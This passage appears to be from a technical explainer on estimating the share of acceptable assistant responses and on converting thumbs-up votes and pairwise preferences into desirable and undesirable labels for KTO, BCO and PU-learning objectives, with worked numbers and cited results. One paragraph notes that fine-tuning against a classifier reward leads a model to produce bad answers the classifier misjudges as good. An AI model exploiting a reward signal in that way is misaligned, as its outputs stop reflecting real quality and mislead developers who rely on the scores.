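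Using a judge doesn't always improve the estimate. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with estimating the win rate directly from the same number of human labels. The human labels alone gave a more precise estimate every time. Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close, so newer models may do better. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

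A judge not trained for the task has no training share to put into the correction formula. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, instead use the model's average prediction on unlabeled development data, much as Alexandari and colleagues do. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, using five text-classification datasets with simulated label shift. EM reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks where its calibration was worst, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labeled data helped far more. This result suggests that a developer with a few hundred ratings should use them to recalibrate the judge, although none of the five tasks involved judging response quality.

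### When the votes break the assumption

All of this depends on label shift, which holds if voting depends only on whether a response is acceptable. The responses with a thumbs-up are then a random sample of the acceptable ones, and those with a thumbs-down are a random sample of the rest, so the classifier's error rates on the responses with votes also apply to the whole log.

This estimate fails when angry users vote on different topics from contented ones. In the earlier log, account and technical answers were equally common and equally good, but account answers drew 1,200 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, while technical answers drew the reverse. In the extreme case, a classifier learns only the topic and accepts every account answer. Measured on the votes, its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 25%. It accepts half of the log, so the estimated share is (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75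 − 0.25) = 50%, but the true share is 80%. With 800 held-out votes of each kind, the margin of error is only about 4 points, so the developer would see no sign of the problem in the output. A classifier that had also learned something about quality would give a better estimate, but the topic would still bias it.

The differences can be large in real products. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system, described in an earlier publication of theirs, in which the strength of the selection differed by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction.

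Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. The developer weights the labeled examples by the estimated class weights and tests whether their features match those of the unlabeled data. If label shift holds, the two should differ only by chance. In the topic example, though, the estimated share of 50% gives both classes a weight of 1. Account answers make up half of the votes and half of the log, so a check on topics passes. It passes because the estimator chose the share that made the classifier's predictions match, and the classifier predicted from topic alone. The check can catch this failure if it uses features the classifier ignored, or if the share comes from another source. With the correct 80% from rated responses, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and account answers make up 65% of the weighted votes, compared with 50% of the log.

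A more direct test is to run the classifier on the 400 randomly sampled responses that raters have already judged. The topic classifier accepts 75% of the responses with a thumbs-up but only about 50% of those the raters found acceptable, a difference far too large to be chance. The test is less precise for unacceptable responses because the sample contains only about 80 of them, so a false-positive rate of 20% would have a margin of error of almost 9 points.

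### A new model with new mistakes

An update to the assistant may change the classifier's error rates. Suppose the old version's bad answers were mostly incomplete, and the classifier usually rejected them, while the new version's bad answers are complete but wrong. The classifier's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 50%. If 80% of responses are still acceptable, the classifier now accepts 82% of them, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 89%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the share of acceptable responses had risen by 9 points.

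Fiedler (2026) found this problem with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well for Qwen, with a gap of 0.38 between its true-positive and false-positive rates, but hardly at all for Gemma, where the gap was 0.09. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias but left a confidence interval from −64 to +53 points.

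A refined version of the difference estimator, which used human labels on each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. This result seems to conflict with the advice of Lee and colleagues because they address a different problem. They consider a labeled set whose true share of good responses differs from that of the new data, while Fiedler considers a judge whose error rates differ. A developer who can rate a fresh random sample from the current model avoids both problems and can use the difference estimator. With only old votes, the developer has to assume that the error rates have stayed the same.

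That assumption is especially risky during fine-tuning. If the classifier supplies the reward, training leads the model to produce more of the answers the classifier accepts, including bad ones it misclassifies as good. The false-positive rate is therefore likely to rise during training, and the developer would need new ratings after each substantial update.

### What the correction changes in training

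A developer who uses the classifier only to pick the best of several responses to a prompt doesn't need the correction. Adding 1.39 to every log-odds doesn't change their order, so the classifier picks the same response whether the true share is 20% or 80%.

The offset does matter when there is a cut-off. Suppose a developer uses the classifier to label new responses and marks any that score below 0.5 as undesirable. A response with an uncorrected score of 0.3 would get an undesirable label, even though its corrected probability of being good is 63%. An assistant trained on these labels would learn to avoid responses that are probably good. After the correction, only responses with an uncorrected score below 0.2 get an undesirable label.

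The correction can also matter when the probability itself is the reward. Suppose one style of answer always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both average 0.5, so training on average reward favors neither. After the correction, the steady style averages 0.8 and the erratic one 0.64, because a score of 0.9 has little room to rise. Training now favors the steady style, even though the order of individual responses hasn't changed.

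KTO and BCO train the policy directly on the labels, so there is no separate score to correct afterwards. The developer also can't add a constant to the implied reward of every response, because that would make every response more likely, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to 1. The developer has to apply the correction to the training examples instead, for instance with the class weights of 1.6 and 0.4. As with the assistant's refund answers earlier, the weights can reverse the direction of training, so that the policy learns to give a kind of answer more often even if only 30% of its votes are thumbs-up. If label shift holds, this is reasonable, since 63% of those answers are acceptable. If the thumbs-up came mainly from users who vote more readily on that topic, the assistant could learn to repeat bad answers.

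## Turning comparisons into good and bad labels

A developer who splits preference pairs for KTO or BCO by marking winners desirable and losers undesirable gets equal numbers of each label, regardless of the true share of desirable outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this split naive. They expected a more careful conversion to work better but left it to future research.

### How many labels the split gets wrong

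Suppose the help assistant's developer samples two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. As before, 80% of responses are acceptable, and we assume for now that the quality of each response in a pair is independent of the other's. The rater never prefers an unacceptable response to an acceptable one, and picks at random between two of the same quality. Both responses are acceptable in 640 pairs, exactly one in 320, and neither in 40. So 640 of the 1,000 losers are acceptable, while only 40 of the winners are unacceptable.

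If *q* is the true share of acceptable responses, the loser of a comparison is acceptable only when both responses are, which has probability *q*². The winner is acceptable when at least one response is, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)².

| True share | Unacceptable winners | Acceptable losers | All labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 9% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% | 64% | 34% |
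| 95% | 0.3% | 90% | 45% |

When the model is weak, the main danger is that training reinforces bad answers. As the model improves, more of the labeling errors are good answers marked undesirable, so a conversion that did little harm to an early version can do much more to a later one.

The errors don't reverse the overall direction of training. At 80%, an acceptable response wins 60% of its comparisons and an unacceptable one wins 10%. At 95%, though, acceptable responses win only 52.5%, so the push toward them is weak. For a particular kind of answer, what matters is how it compares with the rest. If a fraction *a* of those answers are acceptable, they win this share of their comparisons:

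½ + ½(*a* − *q*)

If answers that open with a clarifying question are acceptable 75% of the time but win only 47.5% of comparisons, an assistant trained with equal class weights learns to avoid them. If only 30% of all responses were acceptable, a kind of answer that was acceptable 40% of the time would win 55% of comparisons and become more likely. The split therefore measures each kind of answer against the model's own average, however good or bad that average is. This is arguably reasonable for a single prompt, because the probability can move to better answers, but the model may also learn to avoid clarifying questions on prompts where it should ask one.

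Real raters also don't choose at random between two good answers. Suppose long and short answers are equally likely to be good, and raters choose the longer one whenever quality is the same. If 80% of answers are truly good, a short answer beats a long one only 16% of the time, and the model learns to avoid short answers. At 95%, a short answer wins only 5% of the time, because fewer pairs differ in quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which compares ways of collecting feedback, warns that comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences, such as tone and style.

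### Prompts, raters and the choice of pairs

Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the assistant always answers half of the prompts acceptably and answers the other half acceptably 60% of the time. The true share of acceptable responses is still 80%, but now 68% of losers are acceptable and 8% of winners are unacceptable. Every undesirable label on the easier half of the prompts is wrong. The variance of the true share across prompts adds to both error rates. In the extreme case, where each prompt gets only acceptable answers or only unacceptable ones, 80% of losers are acceptable and 20% of winners are unacceptable.

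Rater mistakes also affect both the good and bad labels. If raters pick the wrong response in a fifth of the pairs where only one is acceptable, acceptable losers rise from 64% to 70% and unacceptable winners from 4% to 10%. The frequency of such mistakes is hard to estimate from published agreement rates, because some disagreement may not be error. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful responses, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two responses was more helpful. Even two perfect raters would agree on only 66% of the help assistant's pairs if they flipped coins between equally good responses.

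Developers can also choose which responses to pair, which affects how many losers are acceptable. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and 62.5% of them are acceptable under Morandi and Viswanathan's cutoff of 7 out of 10. If the four were independent, 39% of losers would be acceptable with two responses paired at random, 51% with the best paired with a random one of the other three, and 15% with the best paired with the worst. The real figures are probably higher, since the four responses share a prompt.

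*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes pairs built from the best and worst responses of a pool of models with very unequal ability. On a scale of 1 to 5, 96.7% of the rejected responses scored below 2 and about 0.4% scored 4 or more. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that UltraFeedback's own way of choosing pairs gave rejected responses an average score of 3.81, against 4.75 for chosen ones, and warns that strong rejected responses weaken the training signal. Very weak rejected responses are nearly all labeled correctly, but a capable model probably has little to learn from failures that only a much weaker model would produce.

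### Acceptable losers in public datasets

The clearest measurements come from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether responses in two widely used preference datasets were safe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of rejected responses were safe, because the rejected response was often just the less helpful one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of chosen responses were unsafe, because the chosen response only had to be the safer of the two. Splitting the HH-RLHF pairs into good and bad labels would mostly teach a model to avoid safe answers, and splitting the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would mostly teach it to give unsafe ones.

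At most 13% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 18% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF can have a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so keeping only those pairs discards most of the data. A safe response can still be useless, so a careful rater would accept fewer of the HH-RLHF losers than the 87.2% that are safe.

The problem persists with expert raters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' preferences between answers with their safety ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one, and in 4.0% it was less safe. Most of the 46% were therefore ties on safety, and labeling the rejected answer in a tie as undesirable provides no information about safety.

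### Rating each response instead

The direct remedy is to ask for a score on each response and apply a cutoff, but the class ratio then depends partly on the cutoff, and scores are coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses on five-point scales and then compared them. When both had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Scores therefore lose information that matters to a developer who wants to turn good answers into excellent ones, though this may be an advantage when deciding what the model should avoid, since two equally acceptable answers get the same label.

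Absolute standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, where people can call a tie or choose "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. They looked only at pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes between periods that were, on average, about five months apart. If the two answers' qualities were independent, this implies that the share of answers voters found acceptable fell from 61% to 52%.

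The rise also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again, so new voters can't fully explain it. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. A developer who pools a year of absolute labels would therefore mark some responses undesirable that would have passed a few months earlier. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift from one model's results by measuring the drift on other, unchanged models. A developer could do something similar by having raters rejudge a fixed set of responses in every round.

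### Letting raters accept or reject both

Adding two buttons to a comparison can let raters judge each response in absolute terms. Suppose the help assistant's raters can answer "both acceptable" or "both unacceptable", and pick a winner only when exactly one response is acceptable. The 1,000 pairs then give 1,600 desirable labels and 400 undesirable ones, all correct and in the true ratio of 4:1. But if raters keep choosing the better of two acceptable responses, the other will again be labelled undesirable.

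Chatbot Arena's buttons don't quite do this, because a tie can mean two good answers or two mediocre ones. Over the whole period Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". If the two answers are independent, the "both are bad" rate should equal (1 − *q*)², which puts the true share of good answers, *q*, at 59%. If each prompt got only good answers or only bad ones, the share would be 83%. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports 129 "both are bad" votes out of 1,291 at a smaller site, which by the same reasoning puts the share between 68% and 90%. A "both are bad" button narrows the range but can't replace a set of rated responses.

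A "both bad" option on its own removes mislabeled winners but not mislabeled losers. If the help assistant's developer drops the 40 pairs in which both responses fail, no unacceptable winners remain, but 640 of the remaining 960 losers are acceptable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes a pair if even one of its three to five raters says that neither response is valid. This is sensible for training a reward model on comparisons, but when each response gets its own label, it discards some of the responses most likely to deserve an undesirable label.

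The earlier HelpSteer2 project left out a "both good" option so that raters would have to choose and would look harder for differences. This suits pairs better than single labels, because raters must mark one answer as worse even when both are acceptable.

### Dropping near-ties and combining comparisons

Developers who train on pairs often discard the close ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept only pairs in which the rater called one response "better" or "significantly better". The HelpSteer2 team excluded the 22% of pairs on which raters' preferences averaged about zero. Labels on such pairs are hard to learn from. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the human-preferred response 80.7% of the time when the preference was strong, but 54.7% when it was negligible.

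In the idealized example, dropping every pair of equal quality leaves 320 pairs with no wrong labels. But the bar stays at the model's average. Answers that open with a clarifying question win 43% of their remaining comparisons, down from 47.5%, so with equal weights, training pushes against them more strongly. The filter also removes all the easy prompts, where every response was acceptable. In practice, a filter on preference strength also leaves some acceptable responses among the losers, because a good answer can lose clearly to an excellent one.

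The filter may remove a lot of data when both responses come from the same model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that a typical pair of models in Chatbot Arena ties in 11.4% of votes, and a closely matched pair in 21.1%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) puts ties at 44% between versions of one model and 35% between unrelated models, but these figures probably include "both are bad" votes.

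Keeping only one response from each pair, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in some experiments, removes the pairing, but each label still comes from a comparison, so 64% of the help assistant's undesirable labels would still be wrong.

Comparing each response several times helps more. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, found that marking an image desirable if it had won at least once worked better than requiring it to win every time. A possible reason appears in the help assistant's numbers. If each response is compared with three random others, requiring it to win every time puts 76% of undesirable labels on acceptable responses, while requiring only one win puts 26% there. The one-win rule also puts about 7% of desirable labels on unacceptable responses, which seems a reasonable trade-off, but the developer has to pay for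 the extra comparisons.

### Learning acceptability from comparisons

A developer who can't collect new data can try to undo the mixing statistically. In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020) train a classifier of single examples from comparisons alone, treating winners and losers as two mixtures of the same two classes. For the help assistant, 96% of winners and 64% of losers are acceptable. Suppose that 48.4% of winners and 35.6% of losers link to a help page. Solving one equation for winners and one for losers shows that 50% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones have a link. That gap is 40 points, compared with 13 between winners and losers. Feng and colleagues build the same correction into the classifier's loss.

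The method requires the true share of acceptable responses. If the developer wrongly assumed 70%, the estimate for unacceptable responses would be 21% instead of 10%. The formulas also assume that pairs in the wrong order are discarded, whereas preference data records the other response as the winner, which amounts to swapping the pair. At a true share of 80%, 76% of losers are acceptable if such pairs are discarded and 64% if they are swapped, so a developer with ordinary preference data has to rework the proportions. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (2023) reports that swapping such pairs in one of Feng and colleagues' methods helped only marginally, even though it kept more data, perhaps because the data no longer matched the assumed proportions.

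In Feng and colleagues' tests, the plain split was least accurate when the classes were unequal. When positives made up 20%, 50% and 80% of examples, a linear model trained on the plain split classified handwritten digits with 75%, 91% and 73% accuracy. Their best method overall reached 93%, 93% and 94%. With neural networks on four image datasets, the plain split came last at every share. However, Feng and colleagues gave the methods the true share of positives and generated the wrong labels from their own formulas. Human raters tend to pick the better of two acceptable responses, so the acceptable responses that lose are worse than typical acceptable ones. This breaks the assumption behind the subtraction.

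Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, instead use comparisons to find the reward cutoff that best separates winners from losers. They then label unpaired responses above the cutoff as good and those below it as bad. They prove that a clean cutoff exists if winners' and losers' rewards are far enough apart. With a good model, the rewards are often too close, since an acceptable response can win one comparison and lose the next.

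The cutoff depends on what share of the unpaired responses the developer assumes are good. If pairs are random and the rewards rank responses as raters would, exactly that share of responses scores above the cutoff. A developer who assumes 50% would label half of the help assistant's responses bad, though only 20% are. Comparisons can't correct this assumption, because raters would pick the same winners if every response improved by the same amount.

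## Treating rejected responses as unlabeled instead of bad

When the help assistant's developer splits comparisons into single labels, 64% of the undesirable labels are on acceptable responses, and the data doesn't show which ones. PU learning treats the losers as unlabeled and uses responses known to be acceptable to work out how much the acceptable losers add to the loss, without identifying them. Suppose raters check the 1,000 winners and remove the 40 unacceptable ones, leaving 960 known positives and 1,000 losers.

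The approach assumes, as Charles Elkan and Keith Noto did in 2008, that the labeled positives are a random draw from all the positives. If that holds, a classifier trained to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones also learns which examples are positive. Suppose every acceptable response has a 30% chance of being labeled. A response that is certainly acceptable then scores 0.3, and one with an even chance of being acceptable scores 0.15. Dividing each score by 0.3 gives the probability that the response is acceptable. The developer can estimate the 30% by averaging the classifier's scores on labeled positives it wasn't trained on.

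### Subtracting the hidden good answers

Write *c* for the contamination rate. A classifier's average loss for calling the losers bad has two parts, one from the acceptable losers and one from the rest:

loss on losers = c × (loss on acceptable) + (1 − c) × (loss on unacceptable)

Every term here is the loss for calling a response bad. Moving one term across gives the identity behind most modern PU learning:

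(1 − c) × (loss on unacceptable) = (loss on losers) − c × (loss on known positives)

The last step replaces the acceptable losers, which the developer can't identify, with the known positives. The two groups should look the same on average if both are random draws. The developer can then measure everything on the right-hand side and train against bad responses without confirming that any particular response is bad.

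The earlier classifier accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 20% of unacceptable ones. If every accepted loser counts as an error, its apparent error rate is 64.8%, because it accepts 576 of the 640 acceptable losers and 72 of the 360 unacceptable ones. Subtracting 0.64 × 0.9 for the acceptable losers leaves 0.072, and dividing by 0.36 gives the correct rate of 20%. Without this correction, the classifier could lower its apparent error rate by rejecting more acceptable responses.

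*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) credits du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama with the first unbiased loss of this kind, in 2014, and a more general version in 2015. "Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over many samples. The 2014 version worked only for losses with a certain symmetry, which matters a great deal for KTO.

In the standard setting, the unlabeled set is a sample of all responses, so its share of positives is the true share. Rejected responses are worse than average, so *c* is 64% here rather than 80%. For signals such as hearts or copies, where nearly every response goes unlabeled, *c* is close to the true share.

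### Why the estimate can fall below zero

The difference between two estimated losses can be negative, even though a loss can't. Suppose a large network memorizes its training data, giving every rejected response a very low score and every known positive a very high one. Its loss for labeling the rejected responses bad is then near zero, while its loss for labeling the known positives bad might be 10, since the usual logistic loss has no upper limit. The estimate becomes 0 − 0.64 × 10 = −6.4, and the network can lower it further by raising the scores of the 960 known positives.

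Kiryo and colleagues showed this with a small network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, given 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The training loss went below zero while the loss on new digits rose. Their remedy is to replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

max(0, loss on losers − c × loss on known positives)

In practice, when the difference for a small batch of examples falls below zero, the algorithm takes a training step that raises it. The network trained with the clamp had the lowest final loss on new digits of any method compared. The clamp makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. In three of four larger tests, each on a different dataset with 1,000 known positives, the clamped method beat an ordinary classifier trained with a few hundred confirmed negatives.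 In the fourth, the two performed about equally well.

Kiryo and colleagues also repeat a rule from earlier work for when PU learning should beat ordinary training. With 1,000 known positives, 100,000 losers and a contamination rate of 64%, PU learning should do better only if the developer has fewer than about 240 confirmed unacceptable responses. The rule is rough because it compares upper bounds on the error. Still, raters would find 240 unacceptable responses by checking about 660 losers, which many developers could afford.

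### Learning one person's style

The first method to put this correction into a loss like BCO's appears to be C-BPO, from Ma and colleagues, whose model learns one user's style from that user's writing and other people's. Its loss is

D⁺ + [1 / (1 − α)] × max(0, U⁻ − α · D⁻)

D⁺ is the average loss for treating the user's own text as desirable, D⁻ is the loss for treating the same text as undesirable, and U⁻ is the loss for treating other people's text as undesirable. The coefficient α replaces the contamination rate. The individual losses are −log σ(u) for desirable text and −log σ(−u) for undesirable text, where *u* is the implied reward minus the reference point and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

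At the start of training, every implied reward is zero, so if the clamp is inactive, the corrected loss pushes every example in the same direction as the uncorrected one, but 1/(1 − α) times as hard. Later, as a desirable example's implied reward rises, the upward push on it fades in BCO, while in C-BPO part of it remains. If α is above one half, the push in C-BPO grows. The user's own text therefore keeps reinforcing whatever it shares with other people's text, such as knowledge of how to write a headline.

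Ma and colleagues set α by adapting Elkan and Noto's method. They train a classifier to tell the user's writing from other people's, average its scores over the other people's writing, and divide that by its average score on held-out writing by the user. The estimate was close to the best value they found by trial. But the method assumes that positives and negatives never look alike, which Kiryo and colleagues call unrealistic. If it were applied to equal numbers of the help assistant's known positives and losers, with features only as informative as the 90%/20% classifier above, it would estimate a contamination rate of 83% when the true rate is 64%. If the features carried no information about quality, the estimate would be 100%.

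Samples of other people's writing usually outnumber the user's, so an average over a mixed batch would shift the reference point toward the larger class. C-BPO instead keeps a separate running average of implied rewards for each class and sets the reference point halfway between the two averages.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks from two personalization benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for a model built on Mistral-7B. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

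| Task | Fine-tuning on the user's writing only | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO, which use other people's writing as negatives without correction, did worse on these tasks than ignoring that writing altogether. They fell further behind when the other writers resembled the user, and the best α was higher, as one would expect if shared features were the problem. Ma and colleagues also found that, in a group of similar users, BCO considerably lowered the probability of other people's text, while C-BPO lowered it much less.

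The C-BPO experiments also varied the amount of other people's writing. When the user's history was short, C-BPO did worse with 1.5 times as much writing from other people as from the user than it did with equal amounts. Without the separate running averages, it did worse than fine-tuning on the user's writing alone. So some of C-BPO's advantage on unbalanced data comes from the steadier reference point those averages provide.

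The theory has a gap because no text by another person is actually the target user's, so α isn't the share of anything one could count. Ma and colleagues argue that each text mixes shared and personal features and that the subtraction cancels the penalty on the shared ones. This intuition is reasonable, but the identity doesn't prove it. The identity arguably fits responses that lose comparisons better, since those really are a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable ones, but the five tasks don't test that case.

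### Copies and clicks

A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but people copy facts and code far more often than conversation. A random draw from the good responses would contain plenty of good conversation, and the copied responses contain little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to handle this with a method called ImplicitRM. It trains two estimators, one for the probability that a response is good and one for the probability that the user is in a position to react at all. This sorts responses into four groups:

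| | User would react to a good answer | User wouldn't react |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | Copied | Not copied |
| Bad response | Not copied | Not copied |

Only the first group, good answers that reach users who would react, is visible. For an uncopied response, the method estimates the probability of each of the other three groups. Suppose an answer in casual conversation has an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of reaching a user who would react. The chance of no copy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92%, and the chance of a good answer and no reaction is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Since 72/92 is about 78%, the uncopied answer is labeled 78% good and 22% bad for training. A factual answer with the same chance of being good but a 70% chance of a reaction is labeled only 55% good, because a missing copy is stronger evidence of a bad answer when users usually react. The method updates both estimators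 on these fractional labels, recomputes the labels, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but getting them right is hard. Copy data can be used to estimate only the product of the two probabilities, so an answer with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of a reaction looks the same as one with a 10% chance of being good and an 80% chance of a reaction. Swapping the two estimators also leaves the objective unchanged, so nothing in it ties either one to quality. The help assistant's votes had the same problem.

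The ImplicitRM paper tested its method by simulating reactions on three rated datasets. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every unlabeled response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Clamped PU loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM without the "good, not copied" group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
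| ImplicitRM with a frozen reaction estimator | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the first two datasets, the ordinary PU correction achieved most of the improvement over the naive method. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method fell from about 0.65 when 10% of good responses had labels to 0.10 when 90% did.

Reward models trained this way also helped in later fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, after training with ImplicitRM's rewards, compared with 0.84 for the naive reward model and 0.91 for the best alternative. However, the simulation gave every good response the same chance of a label, as in Elkan and Noto's random draw. The results therefore don't show whether the method works for users who copy factual answers but ignore good conversational ones.

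*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea without the subtraction. For each prompt, it takes one answer from a strong model as the known positive and treats several answers from a small model as unlabeled. The small model scores its own answers against the strong model's, and training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones. On geometry problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4o from 61% to 72%, while DPO with the small model's answer always as the loser lowered it to 46%. The method that treated answers as unlabeled also sampled more of them per prompt, so the treatment of the small model's answers may not explain the whole gap.

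### When random contamination leaves the optimum alone

There is a good argument that some developers don't need any of this. It applies to losses whose penalties for calling a response good and for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. KTO's loss has this property while its reference point stays fixed, because the penalties are 1 − σ(u) and 1 − σ(−u), which sum to 1.

Let *a* be the acceptable share of the desirable examples and *b* that of the undesirable ones. Write *P* and *N* for the average loss from calling acceptable and unacceptable responses good, and *K* for the constant. If both classes have equal total weight, then

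desirable loss = aP + (1 − a)N

undesirable loss = b(K − P) + (1 − b)(K − N)

sum = (a − b) × [P + (K − N)] + K(1 − a + b)

The bracket is the loss the developer would have with perfectly clean labels, and the last term doesn't depend on the model. Contamination therefore multiplies the clean-label loss by *a* − *b* but doesn't change which model is best, and the developer doesn't need to know the contamination rate. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, trace this result to van Rooyen and colleagues and show what happens with other losses.

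For random comparisons, *a* is 1 − (1 − q)² and *b* is q², so the factor is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.32 when 80% of responses are acceptable and 0.095 when 95% are. The noise in the data doesn't shrink with the signal, so to learn as well as with clean data, the developer needs roughly ten times as many labels at 80% and more than a hundred times as many at 95%.

With equal total weights, the PU subtraction then does nothing useful for such a loss, because it only scales the signal back up. With unequal weights, the correction is equivalent to choosing different class weights, as du Plessis and colleagues recognized in 2014. Class weights therefore have a stronger effect than they appear to. Among the help assistant's original labels, 96% of desirable responses and 64% of undesirable ones are acceptable. If the developer counts undesirable labels twice, the net weight on acceptable responses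 is 0.96 − 2 × 0.64 = −0.32, so training pushes acceptable responses down. If the developer weights desirable labels 4:1 to match the true share, training pushes acceptable responses up with a net weight of 3.2 and unacceptable ones down with a net weight of 0.2, a ratio of 16:1. Weighting the labels about 1.86:1 would give the intended 4:1.

The logistic losses in BCO and C-BPO lack this property because the sum of their two penalties grows as a score moves away from the reference point in either direction. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that contamination then leaves an extra term that depends on the model. In the help assistant's data, 64% of losers are acceptable and 4% of winners are unacceptable, so this term discourages confident scores on acceptable responses sixteen times as strongly as on unacceptable ones.

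If training could set each score freely, a kind of answer that was always acceptable would win 60% of its comparisons, and its score would settle at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 above the reference point. A kind that was never acceptable would win 10%, and its score would settle 2.2 below the reference point. The model would learn to avoid bad answers much more strongly than to favor good ones. Both scores would still have the right sign, so the extra term matters most when the model isn't flexible enough to score every kind of answer separately.

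Charoenphakdee and colleagues measured the difference on small classification tasks in which 65% of the "positive" examples and 45% of the "negative" ones were truly positive. On a mushroom dataset, a symmetric loss shaped like KTO's gave 94% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), compared with 81% for the logistic loss. On a spam dataset, the figures were 81% and 73%. With clean labels, the two losses did not differ significantly. On harder image tasks, however, models trained with the symmetric loss sometimes became worse at ranking examples as training continued.

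The advantage looks smaller in language models. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them. On UltraFeedback, swapping 40% of the pairs cut the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO's logistic loss, and from 63.3% to 60.7% with a symmetric loss. More than half of the symmetric loss's final 5-point lead existed before they swapped any pairs. Swapped pairs also differ from pairs in which the loser is acceptable, which cause no error in pair training if the winner really was better.

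KTO's reference point also changes during training, so the proof is only approximate for KTO. More importantly, both the proof and the PU identity assume that acceptable responses in both classes come from the same distribution.

### Acceptable losers are weaker than acceptable winners

Real comparisons violate that assumption, as they did for Feng and colleagues' subtraction. Suppose 40% of the help assistant's responses are excellent, 40% are adequate and 20% are unacceptable, and raters always pick the response with the better grade. The contamination rate is still 64%, but most of the acceptable responses that get rejected are now adequate rather than excellent.

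| Grade | Winners | Losers | Losers after PU correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 640 | 160 | −267 |
| Adequate | 320 | 480 | 267 |
| Unacceptable | 40 | 360 | 360 |

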